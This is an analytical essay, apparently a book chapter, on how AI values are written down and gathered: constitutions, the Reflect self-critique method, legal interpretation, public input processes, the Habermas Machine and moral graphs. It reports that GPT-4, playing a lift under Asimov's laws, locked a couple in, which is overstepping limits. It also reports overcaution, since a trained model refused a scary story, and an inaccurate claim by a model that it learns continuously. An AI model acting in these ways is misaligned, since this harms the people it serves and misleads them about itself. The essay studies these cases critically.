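Edelman and colleagues compare writing down values to programming in a language that doesn't check whether the pieces fit together. If a system recommends something harmful, its developers can't easily tell whether it misread "helpful", "safe" or the relation between them. If they add "but be safe", the system might start refusing all medical questions. Even if they know how a system behaves under two principles, they can't infer how it will behave under three.

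They exempt law from this criticism because legal systems have precedents, procedures for interpretation and duties attached to particular roles. They list OpenAI's Model Spec as an example of text without such structure, but that doesn't fit the 2025 version very well. That version assigned some of its rules to a "platform" level, made exceptions, and compared the model to a conscientious employee, which is a role with duties. It also used worked examples, and Zhang and colleagues argued from the tobacco example to the vaccine essay much as a lawyer argues from a decided case to a new one.

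The criticism fits Anthropic's early constitutions better. Those were lists of separate principles, and training used one principle at a time. A model could therefore learn to favour the most helpful answer in one comparison and the most cautious answer in the next, with nothing in the procedure to relate the two. Anthropic's 2026 constitution is much more detailed, so evidence about the old lists doesn't transfer directly to it.

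A set of principles can have some structure but still lack the right kind. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which have an explicit order of priority. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. He and colleagues put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under these laws. A passenger had told it that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. After learning that some time had passed, it let them out because further confinement might do more harm than good.

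Preventing harm came before obedience, as Asimov wrote, but GPT-4 had to decide what counted as harm. A reason for the ranking might have helped. If obedience came second because people sometimes give orders that endanger others, that would be a poor reason to imprison two people who had threatened nobody. A developer could also explain that helpfulness matters because it serves goals people would stand by, and that exams matter because other people rely on the grades. Those reasons support explaining the concepts when the exam is graded and giving the answers when it's only for practice. Such reasons can be expressed in ordinary text, and though they still need interpretation, they help guide it.

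### Checking an answer against several principles

Another approach, described in *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), keeps the principles as they are and has the model check its answer against all of them, without further training. The model answers with the whole constitution in its prompt, then rates its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating is below 3, it critiques and revises the answer.

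The study tested three models on two sets of 500 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. One set had a constitution of 12 principles and the other had one of 10. GPT-4.1 rated each answer on every principle, and the table below shows how often it gave a 1 or 2, which counts as a violation.

| Constitution and model | Principles in the prompt only | With Reflect |
|---|---|---|
| 12 principles, GPT-4.1-Mini | 7.7% | 3.5% |
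| 12 principles, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3% | 13.3% |
| 12 principles, Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| 10 principles, GPT-4.1-Mini | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 10 principles, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| 10 principles, Mistral-7B | 13.8% | 7.7% |

Violations fell in every case. GPT-4.1 agreed with human raters 81–89% of the time about whether an answer broke a principle, roughly as often as the raters agreed with each other. But Bell and colleagues warn that GPT-4.1 probably favours answers that mention each principle explicitly.

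Their own example shows how an answer can fit the principles better without being much wiser. A user asks where to buy a gun to protect his family. The constitution includes principles about considering different cultural perspectives, asking for missing context and being concise. The first answer lists places that sell guns in the United States and recommends checking local law. The model gives it a 2 for cultural perspectives, so it adds a paragraph about how communities differ in their attitudes to guns. The new answer is longer, but nothing in the critique addresses whether the addition is worth the loss of concision. The model also doesn't add a question about whether the family is in danger, because it had given the first answer a 3 for asking about missing context, which is just enough to pass.

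The procedure has no step for deciding that one principle should take priority over another. It searches for an answer that avoids a low rating on any principle, which tends to favour compromise. For the take-home exam, the model would probably explain the concepts without giving the answers. That may well be right for a graded exam, but the model can reach a compromise that passes every check without working out why it's right.

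In a sequel, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), Bell, Zhang and colleagues train models to do this checking themselves. The smaller model writes a draft, and a larger model criticises it and revises it where needed. The smaller model then learns to imitate the whole sequence. Each example comes with 8 to 15 principles drawn from a pool of 125, so the model learns to work with whatever principles it gets. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model when a judge prefers its revision to its draft. To stop it from writing bad drafts that are easy to improve, the judge also compares the draft with an answer from the original, untrained model.

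The evaluation covered five models and used principles that hadn't appeared in training. A judge that saw the principles preferred the trained model's answers between 82.5% and 94.7% of the time when the original model had the same principles in its prompt. It preferred them between 66.8% and 86.9% of the time when the untrained model used the earlier Reflect procedure. In a smaller check across general, medical and financial principles, the majority of human annotators preferred the trained model in about 85% of comparisons, while the judge preferred it in 91%.

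Bell and colleagues say that the models learned to reason more effectively, not just to revise more often, but the evidence for this is mixed. The trained models revised their drafts over 90% of the time, while the untrained ones ranged from 21% to 99%. In cases where both the trained and untrained versions revised, three of the trained models still won clearly. The other two won 55% and 59% of the time, with margins of error that included 50%.

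Even a clear win would be evidence that the model reasons *from* principles, not that it reasons *about* them. The model is rewarded for keeping to the format, staying within a length limit and producing answers that fit the principles better, so a critique can help it earn rewards without giving a good reason. Bell and colleagues concede that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Experiments in *Constitutional AI* support the same worry, since large models did about as well without the critique.

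The principles in the earlier *Reflect* tests show the difference. Bell and colleagues chose some that the models hadn't been trained to follow, including one that called for a historical parallel from a non-Western context. A person reasoning about that principle would soon ask why every answer needs such a parallel. A model would score worse if its answer raised that question instead of supplying the parallel. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that *Reflect* takes the principles as given, which is reasonable for a hospital that wants its chatbot to follow hospital policy. But the method fails the second test because it doesn't specify what would make a principle better.

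The written explanations could still help people reflect. Only 7.5% of the trained models' refusals came without an explanation or an alternative, compared with 18.1% of the original models' refusals. If a model refuses to help a student with an exam and explains that other people rely on her grade, she can reply that this exam doesn't count towards a grade. The explanation gives her more to argue with than a bare refusal would, even if it doesn't perfectly describe how the model decided.

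### Rules of interpretation from law

Courts have spent centuries applying general language to cases that lawmakers didn't foresee. He et al. argue that AI developers have copied the idea of written law without the institutions that constrain its interpretation. Judges follow rules of interpretation, and higher courts review their decisions. Courts may strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide anyone's behaviour. They can also consult the record of a law's drafting, but constitutional training has had no equivalent record.

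He and colleagues took 56 rules from an older Claude constitution and asked five open models whether the answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models' verdicts differed in more than half of the conversations. The verdicts differed in more than 85% of conversations for two of these rules, one about recognising a right to equality and the other about wanting only what benefits humanity.

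These results probably exaggerate how ambiguous the original principles were. Anthropic wrote them for comparing answers, along the lines of "choose the answer that more strongly supports equality". He and colleagues turned them into requirements, such as "your response must support equality". If a user asks for a pasta recipe, neither of two recipes supports equality more, so the original principle doesn't matter. Under the rewritten rule, a judge has to decide whether a recipe that never mentions equality has broken it. Some of the disagreement must therefore be about whether a rule applies at all. He and colleagues point out that constitutional training has no explicit check for whether a rule applies.

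They then tried giving the judges a method of interpretation. They measured disagreement by entropy, where p is the share of judges who give each verdict:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

With five judges and a yes-or-no question, this measure of disagreement is 0 if they all agree, about 0.72 if they split four to one, and about 0.97 if they split three to two. He and colleagues wrote 12 interpretive instructions based on legal practice. One is to read a rule narrowly, staying close to its words, and another is to read it broadly, following its purpose. They tested the instructions on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations.

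For each of the five rules, judges disagreed more without any instruction than under most or all of the instructions. The benefit varied by rule. Many of the instructions helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about benefiting humanity. Restricting the available readings doesn't guarantee agreement. If nine of the twelve readings would allow an answer and three would forbid it, limiting judges to the three that forbid it and three that allow it would leave them evenly split.

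He and colleagues also propose rewriting the rules themselves, and report that this too made judgements more consistent. The aim is to find the set of rules C that minimises

the largest value of D(s) over all cases s + λ × Ω(C)

Here D(s) is the disagreement among reasonable interpreters about case s, Ω(C) is a penalty for undesirable features of the rules, such as excessive length, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The formula doesn't require the rules to be good. "Refuse every question about schoolwork" is short and easy to apply consistently, but it would make the assistant useless to students. A developer could add a penalty for bad rules, but would then need a way to tell which rules are bad.

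Removing ambiguity from a rule can also lose it political support, as He and colleagues recognise. Legislators sometimes agree on a vague law because each side expects its own reading to prevail. If a public meeting adopts "the assistant should support learning", strict teachers and desperate students may both vote for it. A rewrite that says whether the assistant may give exam answers will lose one group. But the vague version leaves whoever applies the rule to settle their disagreement, and with a chatbot, that is likely to be a model or an annotator whom neither group chose.

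### Learning from decided cases

Many courts also follow *precedent*, meaning earlier decisions in similar cases. This limits how a judge can interpret vague language and lets people predict how the law will apply to them. It also helps with the problem of application, because a rule's meaning becomes more definite as cases accumulate, without anyone having to foresee them all.

Suppose a panel decides that an assistant should explain the concepts behind a graded take-home exam but not supply the answers. The assistant then gets requests from a job applicant with a take-home coding test, a student practising on last year's paper and a teacher writing an answer key. All three resemble the first case, and the decision alone doesn't show which resemblances matter. If the panel also wrote down its reason, that someone else will rely on the result as evidence of what the person can do, the precedent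 covers the coding test but not the other two requests.

A preference dataset is a huge collection of decided cases without the reasons. Buyl and colleagues note that annotators can in effect set precedents whenever they like. A court's precedents build up slowly enough to be reviewed and corrected, but a trained model can repeat an annotator's mistake across millions of conversations at once. Written reasons would make such mistakes easier to find and let a critic argue that a new case is different or that the reason given was wrong from the start.

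Precedent could therefore do more to satisfy the first test than a bare list of principles does, and it would give people a definite decision to challenge. But decisions that follow precedent can be consistent and still wrong, as when courts have consistently enforced unjust laws. If the panel were wrong about the exam, later assistants would repeat its error with increasing confidence until someone with a good argument and the authority to overrule it did so. In a legal system, higher courts and legislatures have that authority, and the public can influence them to some degree. For an AI company's constitution, the company has it unless it chooses to share it.

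## Does asking the public produce shared reasoning about values?

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let about a thousand Americans write and vote on a constitution for one experimental model. OpenAI has since asked a similar number of people how its models should behave. Both projects gave more people a say, but people can agree on a statement without considering each other's reasons for it, so a public vote for a constitution isn't necessarily evidence that the public reasoned about it.

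### From statements to a constitution

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults that matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers admitted only people who had read news about generative AI and had also talked about it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted spam.

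Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant, 275 statements remained.

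Polis places voters on a map so that people who vote alike are close together, and an algorithm then divides the map into groups. Here it found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. To score a statement s, the researchers multiplied the estimated shares of each group that agreed with it:

score(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group support a statement, it scores only 0.38, even though about three-quarters of all participants support it. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution.

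The scoring rule stopped the larger group from pushing through principles that most of the smaller group rejected, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 law paper, overlooks when it describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". But the rule protects only minorities that show up as a group on the map. A principle that 10% of each group objects to, perhaps because of a disability or a religious belief, scores 0.81 and passes.

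The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own, rather than by deciding how much agreement is enough. They merged similar statements, which left 75 principles, and reworded them for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the concepts overlapped with Anthropic's constitution, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

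The rule also removed the clearest disagreement. One statement put the common good ahead of individual rights, another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, and the rule excluded both because the two groups disagreed about them. This is a reasonable way to find principles that most people accept, but it gives the model no guidance on a question that divided the public. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

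Huang and colleagues also report that polarisation was low. On their index, where 0 means unanimity and 1 means an even split, the median statement scored 0.25, which is a split of about 87% to 13% if nobody passes. They suggest that public participation could transcend partisan divides. That seems too hopeful, because most of the statements were general and few people will vote against fairness or honesty. They acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to implement it.

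### What the trained model did

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's own. The models scored almost the same on general knowledge and school mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. Raters found the two about equally helpful. On harmlessness, they preferred the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time, a lead of 22 Elo points that was barely statistically significant.

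The public model's answers also matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's principles about impartiality. A model that follows principles people chose can therefore give answers that are less like their own.

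None of these tests measures whether the model follows its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had investigated how far such models follow a specific principle. Individual answers give some evidence, though. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model with Anthropic's constitution told one and the public model refused. The public constitution includes the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". The people who voted for that principle were probably worried about a menacing AI rather than scary fiction.

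Huang and colleagues also asked both models whether they could learn new things. The public model answered that it learned and improved continuously, while the other answered that new experiences didn't change its knowledge. The public constitution favours answers that show learning from mistakes, and training seems to have rewarded the claim to learn continuously. The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences between the models, so the answers don't show how often such misreadings happen.

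### Votes for the same words

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that when many people vote for the same comment, we can't tell whether they hold the same value, or whether the comment expresses a value at all. They list six comments that the process supposedly identified as shared values, including "The AI should be fun". Edelman and colleagues later called that statement impossible to apply meaningfully across contexts.

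Their objection is better than their examples, since three of the six examples aren't in the final constitution. It has no principle about being fun. Huang and colleagues list "AI should not give advice" among the statements they rejected for low agreement. The third, about rectifying historical injustices, was one of the researchers' own starting statements. But the constitution does tell the model to choose the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most worthwhile", which are at least as vague as "fun".

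People can support the same definite-sounding principle and still disagree about what it means. Suppose two people vote for "unbiased and objective". One wants the chatbot to present all sides of every question, and the other wants it to follow the evidence even when it favors one side. The constitution includes principles that support each view. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model's answer was a plain no, which would suit only the second voter. If the two had discussed that question before voting, they could have found out that they disagreed.

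Edelman and colleagues also object that free text attracts slogans, such as "Abolish the Police" and "Family Values". A slogan may show only which side someone is on, or it may be shorthand for a considered position on community safety or child welfare. Polis voting removes many partisan slogans because they don't win broad support. For example, a statement that AI should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion didn't pass because too few participants agreed with it. Its supporters might have had a specific worry that others shared, such as being lectured by a chatbot, but the vote gave no one a chance to ask them. Huang and colleagues themselves suggest that letting participants deliberate could produce a more reflective public voice.

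### OpenAI's collective alignment work

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, judged particular answers instead of general statements. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer might be a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their choices, scored a list of criteria and added their own.

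OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the company's Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time, and differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is an imperfect measure of public support for the Spec because the model had already been trained on human preference data, which OpenAI acknowledges probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec.

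The researchers tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the automated version, a model used the rankings and explanations to propose amendments, and kept those that brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed an amendment, and a model judged whether people's written explanations supported the amendment, contradicted it or didn't address it.

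The second method makes better use of people's reasons. An amendment that reproduced their rankings by accident would still fail this check if their explanations contradicted it. In one conversation, the researcher also noticed that participants would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But as the number of participants grows, a researcher can't read everything.

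Participants gave reasons but didn't exchange them with each other, and OpenAI didn't ask them whether the final proposals captured what they meant. They also judged behaviour without weighing trade-offs, so someone could, for instance, favour allowing erotica without considering children's safety. OpenAI's internal reviewers considered such risks afterwards, then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest.

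Later work has made real progress on recording why people prefer the answers they do. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released a dataset that pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria, so that others can inspect why a crowd preferred an answer. Scores based on these criteria also predicted rankings that the researchers had held back. But a criterion such as "presents both sides" explains a ranking, not why both sides deserve a hearing, and people who disagree about that still need to talk to each other. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes continued investment in public input, but staff from across the company have final approval over changes.

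### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind designed a system that lets people respond to what others in their group think, and published the results in *Science* in 2024. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist who emphasised the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, who include several of its developers, explain the procedure:

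1. Each member of a small group, of up to five people, writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a large number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the leading drafts.
4. The members rank these drafts themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
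5. Each member writes a critique of the winning statement, and the system uses the critiques to draft and select revised statements.
6. The members rank the revised statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

This takes about 15 minutes per question. The members learn what the others think through statements the AI has written, and never talk to each other directly.

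The second model is a reward model, like the ones in RLHF, except that it makes a separate prediction for each person. When the developers tested the parts of the system, they found that this simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. The Habermas Machine therefore still depends on predicting preferences well. It differs from ordinary RLHF in that people first write down their views, and they can vote on the drafts and object to the result.

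Over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The lead is modest, but the AI produced its statements in seconds rather than minutes. Group members approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, and groups were less divided on the issue afterwards. The developers had trained the system with 2,110 people from a UK crowd-sourcing platform, where over-65s were under-represented. They later replicated their findings in a demographically representative UK sample, which eases concerns about the choice of participants but isn't an independent replication.

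The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the statements revised after the critiques gave minority opinions more weight than that. If four people want to lower the voting age and one doesn't, the dissenter's critique would have more than a fifth of the influence on the revision. This could be a strength, since an objector may have spotted a flaw that the others would also want to fix, but it could just as well reward people for being hard to please. The measure of influence can't be used to tell which happened, because it doesn't include the quality of the objections.

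### Reasoning together or merely converging

Suppose the system mediates between five people who disagree about whether the worried parent should read her daughter's messages. It proposes the statement "Parents should respect their children's privacy but step in when there is a serious risk." All five might endorse this, even if one thinks any message from an adult stranger is a serious risk and another would wait for a threat. They have agreed on the wording, as did the Polis voters who wanted an "unbiased" chatbot, but they still disagree about what the parent should do.

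In 2025, critics objected to making agreement the goal of deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with each other. Volpe adds that Habermas didn't think deliberation should be structured to end in consensus. Another critic, Palomo Hernández, argues that choices about what to optimise, what data to train on and how to combine opinions already build in a view of what deliberation is for.

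Tessler and colleagues partly answer this by saying that common ground can include a clear account of a disagreement, such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which the group could then discuss or vote on. This would help more with the parent's question than a statement everyone can accept. But the statements in the 2024 experiments took the form "We believe…", so the results don't show how well the system clarifies disagreements.

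Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, is a useful comparison because it doesn't require agreement. Organisers measure the views of a representative sample, give participants balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in moderated small groups, and then measure their views again. A participant who ends up further from the group for a good reason counts as a success. But a change in someone's views doesn't prove they reasoned well, because the briefing or group pressure might have caused it.

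Stanford's online deliberative polls have also used an automated moderator. Tessler and colleagues report that participants rated these discussions about as highly as human-moderated ones on several measures, such as whether the group considered opposing arguments and whether participants learned about people very different from themselves. The moderator in a deliberative poll mainly manages the conversation and makes sure everyone gets to speak. Participants hear the reasons in each other's words, which they can't do with the Habermas Machine.

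Most users of the Habermas Machine also said they had influenced the outcome, and they often reported learning about other viewpoints. They almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, which counts against the idea that they simply gave in. But people can feel they have learned something without being able to state the other side's argument.

Researchers could test for shared reasoning more directly by asking each member to explain an opponent's reason in terms the opponent accepts. They could also show some groups only the final statement and others the opinions behind it too. If both kinds of group changed their minds equally, the statement's wording might explain most of the change. A third test is to ask about a new case, such as a parent who announces monitoring in advance. People who had come to believe that secret monitoring damages trust should object less to this than to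 secret monitoring, while people who had only accepted a compromise would have no particular reason to distinguish the two.

Another sign is consistency within a group, which Tessler and colleagues mention as one measure of deliberative quality. After a good discussion, people who share the same concerns should tend to favour similar policies, so a group could reason well without moving closer to unanimity.

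The outcome can also show that reasons had an influence. In the early 2000s, the US system for allocating donor kidneys considered time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient would gain. Critics asked whether it was unfair to older people and whether it gave enough weight to urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, a new formula weighed ten factors. Unlike the heart-transplant study, the consultation could change which factors were used, but it took 20 years.

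Tessler and colleagues focused the Habermas Machine on combining opinions fairly and set aside the quality of those opinions. If all five members of a group share a factual mistake, the system can produce a well-written group statement that repeats it. They propose adding balanced evidence, as deliberative polls do with briefing materials, or an assistant that helps people test their assumptions.

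### Who chooses the words

Members of a group can reject the AI's statement, but they are still reacting to drafts the AI wrote. Tessler and colleagues say that the 2024 system had no special mechanism for making its drafts diverse. It only avoided proposing the same draft twice. If every draft presents the parent's question as a trade-off between privacy and safety, the group may never consider whether to talk to the daughter first, unless someone raises it in a critique.

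Language models may also be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write in standard English, so the system could misjudge their opinions before they see any drafts. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting people see and correct the predictions. This would help when the system wrongly discarded a draft, but not when an idea was missing from every draft.

The developers found no statistical relationship between bias in the group statements and changes in people's beliefs. This is some evidence against serious steering, but it comes from small groups in experiments where nothing was at stake. Participants also saw the AI's statements as more impartial than those of people acting as mediators. This makes the statements easier to accept, but could also make people less likely to notice a slant. Human mediators have biases too, but these vary from person to person, while a single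 model working with thousands of groups could push them all the same way.

The problem grows with the size of the discussion. Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking approval from a very large group could produce short, bland statements, and that it is already hard to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes some that nobody held. They propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the tables in clusters of ten, and then combining the clusters. The developers haven't yet shown that this works. People could inspect the statement at every level, but the AI would rewrite the group's position three times, and a reason that mattered to one table could disappear without anyone having answered it.

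Large discussions also take a lot of people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators reduce the work of mediating but not of taking part, and proposes that people delegate their part to AI representatives. This would bring in many people who don't have time to deliberate. But if the parent's representative debated overnight and changed its position about reading the messages, the parent would still have to hear the arguments and decide whether they had changed her own mind.

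## Can values be recorded with their reasons and improvements?

If the parent's AI representative debates overnight and changes its position, she needs to know which consideration it gave up, which one replaced it, and the reasons for thinking the replacement is better. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to record this in a structured value model. They compare the model to a grammar, which determines what counts as a sentence but leaves speakers free to say what they like.

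### Limiting what counts as a value

Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to add this structure, and many theories combine them. The simplest is to restrict what a value can be about. On one view, values are criteria for choosing that a person regards as part of living well, so "acquiring wealth" doesn't qualify if the person only wants the money for something else. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend. You want a place that is open and suits an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy matters to you beyond the choice itself. They admit that the distinction is a bit vague, and many cases fall in between. For example, a mother may save money for her children's education and also see thrift as part of being a good parent.

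A model can also tie each value or norm to something people do. In such a model, a rule isn't a norm until a community practises or accepts it, and a value has to come from someone's experience of a real moral situation. This would exclude a slogan that nobody has used to make a decision, but it would still allow bad norms, such as those that slave-owning societies practised and accepted.

Other theories test what a value is good for. The philosopher David Velleman suggests that values emerge when people notice that the same considerations are good from many standpoints. Honesty, unlike a preference that suits one person in one situation, tends to be useful to different people at different times, so people come to recognise it as a value. This group also includes theories that require people to be able to justify norms to each other. Edelman and colleagues call this kind of test basic and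 noncontroversial, but arguments about free speech are often about whom it is good for.

Finally, a model can accept a new value only if that value demonstrably improves on an earlier one. The other restrictions help separate values from cravings and slogans, but they don't help a person who has two genuine values and can't satisfy both.

### Honesty, tact and respect

Two versions of Mara's dilemma show how respect for her friend could, as Edelman and colleagues suggest, decide between honesty and tact. If he plans to send his dull first chapter to publishers next week, honesty should probably come first, because he can still fix the chapter and a string of rejections would hurt more than her criticism. If he is reading it aloud at his birthday party, tact should come first, because he isn't asking for an assessment and couldn't use one. A fixed ranking of honesty and tact would get one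 of these cases wrong. Mara does better by paying attention to what her friend is trying to do and what would help him, which is a large part of respecting him.

To be useful, the new value, "respect", has to come with a description of what to look for. The word alone may only rename the conflict, since a blunt critic and a gentle one can both claim to respect the writer. If the two critics describe what to look for differently, they at least have something more specific to argue about.

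The theory comes from two philosophers. Charles Taylor holds that people use values as a language for evaluating their options, seeing one as noble and another as mundane rather than just wanting one more. As Klingefjord and colleagues present him, he also thinks people can justify moral learning one step at a time. Someone who discovers that an earlier value contained an error or left something out has made an "epistemic gain", and can know this without a final theory of what is good. Ruth Chang, who wrote about hard choices, contributes the idea of a *more comprehensive value* that includes two conflicting values and balances them.

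Taylor's account has an advantage over idealised preferences because nobody has to describe a perfectly informed person at the end of all reflection. But somebody still has to judge whether each step is an improvement, and a person's own belief that he has corrected an error doesn't settle this, since a man who has just joined a sect believes the same.

### From a slogan to a values card

Klingefjord and colleagues turned these ideas into a procedure called *Moral Graph Elicitation*. It asks other people to judge the steps.

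Each participant picks a difficult question that someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl says she is considering an abortion and asks what she should do. The participant says what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and often starts with a rule or a slogan.

A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviews the participant. It usually asks what they pay attention to when they make such choices. If they answer with a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule protects. It can also ask about a time they lived by the value, or about someone they admire and what that person would pay attention to.

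Klingefjord and colleagues call the things a person attends to *attentional policies*. The chatbot checks that these matter to the participant as part of living well, and another prompt turns them into a *values card* with a title and a short summary. The participant can ask for changes to the card until they are satisfied. On the abortion question, some participants wanted ChatGPT to look for ways to help the girl find people with more life experience. Others wanted it to encourage her to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda.

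The format makes vague words more definite. Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards that could all be called honesty. On one, a person attends to doubts about their own claims, on another to how the listener might misunderstand them, and on the third to whether their words feel true to who they are. People who voted for "the AI should be honest" could have meant any of these, and the cards would show which.

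A card still only partly explains why a person holds a value. It lists what they look for, which is much more than a ranking does, but it needn't explain why those things matter. Two scientists might both attend to doubts about their claims, one because overconfidence misleads the public and the other because she thinks pride is a vice.

Before showing a participant a new card, the software searches for an existing card that expresses the same value. If it finds one, the participant sees that card and says whether it represents them. When the researchers later checked these matches with participants, 95% felt that the shared card represented them well.

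### Asking which value is wiser

A set of cards isn't enough to determine what a model should do when the cards conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore ask which of two values is *wiser* in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. They call one value wiser than another for a person if, having learned to choose by it, the person no longer needs the other in that context. The wiser value might clarify what mattered about the older one or balance it with something else.

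GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who makes the change. In one about parenting, the narrator used to instil discipline to foster achievement and growth, then realises that curiosity can be a more powerful way to do so. Each participant reads three such stories and says whether the person became wiser.

This is a better question than "Which value do you prefer?" because participants can see a reason for the change before they judge it. They can also say that neither value improves on the other. Participants agreed that igniting a child's curiosity was wiser than instilling discipline when the problem was motivation, but they didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, so moving between those two would change the focus without correcting anything.

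If most participants agree that a change is an improvement, the researchers draw an arrow, or *edge*, from the old value to the wiser one. The result is a *moral graph*. *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), an earlier report on the trial by the Meaning Alignment Institute, which developed the method, describes stricter rules, under which the researchers discarded an edge if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way or if the answers were widely scattered.

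### A graph of four values, worked by hand

Klingefjord and colleagues choose the winning values in each context using PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. They compare it to filling a unique job. You could ask everyone in the world for the best person they know and then follow the referrals, instead of asking everyone to vote for a candidate.

Suppose the context is "when a beginner asks for feedback on their writing", and participants have drawn three edges. They judge respect wiser than either honesty or tact, for the reasons above. They also judge mentoring wiser than respect, because a mentor also attends to what the writer should try next.

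A value's score is the share of time that someone wandering around this graph would spend on it. At each step, they have an 85% chance of following an arrow to a wiser value and a 15% chance of jumping to one of the four values at random. No arrow leads away from mentoring, so from there they always jump at random.

Random jumps bring the wanderer to each value equally often. Call this share b. Then:

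honesty = b

tact = b

respect = b + 0.85 × (honesty + tact) = 2.7b

mentoring = b + 0.85 × respect ≈ 3.3b

The four shares add up to 1, so b is about 0.125.

| Value | Edges pointing to it | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0 | 0.125 |
| Tact | 0 | 0.125 |
| Respect | 2 | 0.338 |
| Mentoring | 1 | 0.412 |

Respect has more edges, but mentoring wins because it inherits most of the support for respect. Klingefjord and colleagues want this effect because they think averaging people's values, or picking the most popular ones, would favour the "fat middle of wisdom" over its "forward edge".

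The winner can depend on a single edge. If participants hadn't agreed that mentoring was wiser than respect, respect would win with a score of 0.47. In the trial, 500 people judging three stories each would have produced 1,500 judgements for a graph with 100 edges, or at most 15 per edge on average. If the public were evenly divided about a change, at least 10 of 15 judgements would still favour it about 15% of the time. The stricter rules would remove some of these edges.

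PageRank can also contradict a unanimous judgement. Suppose seven lesser values point to respect instead of two. Respect then scores 6.95b and mentoring 6.91b, so respect ranks higher even if everyone thinks mentoring is wiser. The five extra values might be slight variations on honesty that the software failed to merge. The Borda count was similarly sensitive to which answers were on the list.

The moral graph still faces the problem of combining people's judgements. "Wiser than" is a pairwise comparison, like the ones in RLHF, and PageRank is one of many rules for turning those comparisons into a result. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that information about how values fit together might help with the impasses of social choice theory, but they leave the argument for later work. Their inputs are still better than a log of choices, because each comparison concerns a described value in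 a stated context.

### What the trial found

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The other two questions came from a parent whose 10-year-old refuses to do his homework and from someone asking what weapons the January 6th rioters used. The process took about 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a values card. The final graph had 85 values.

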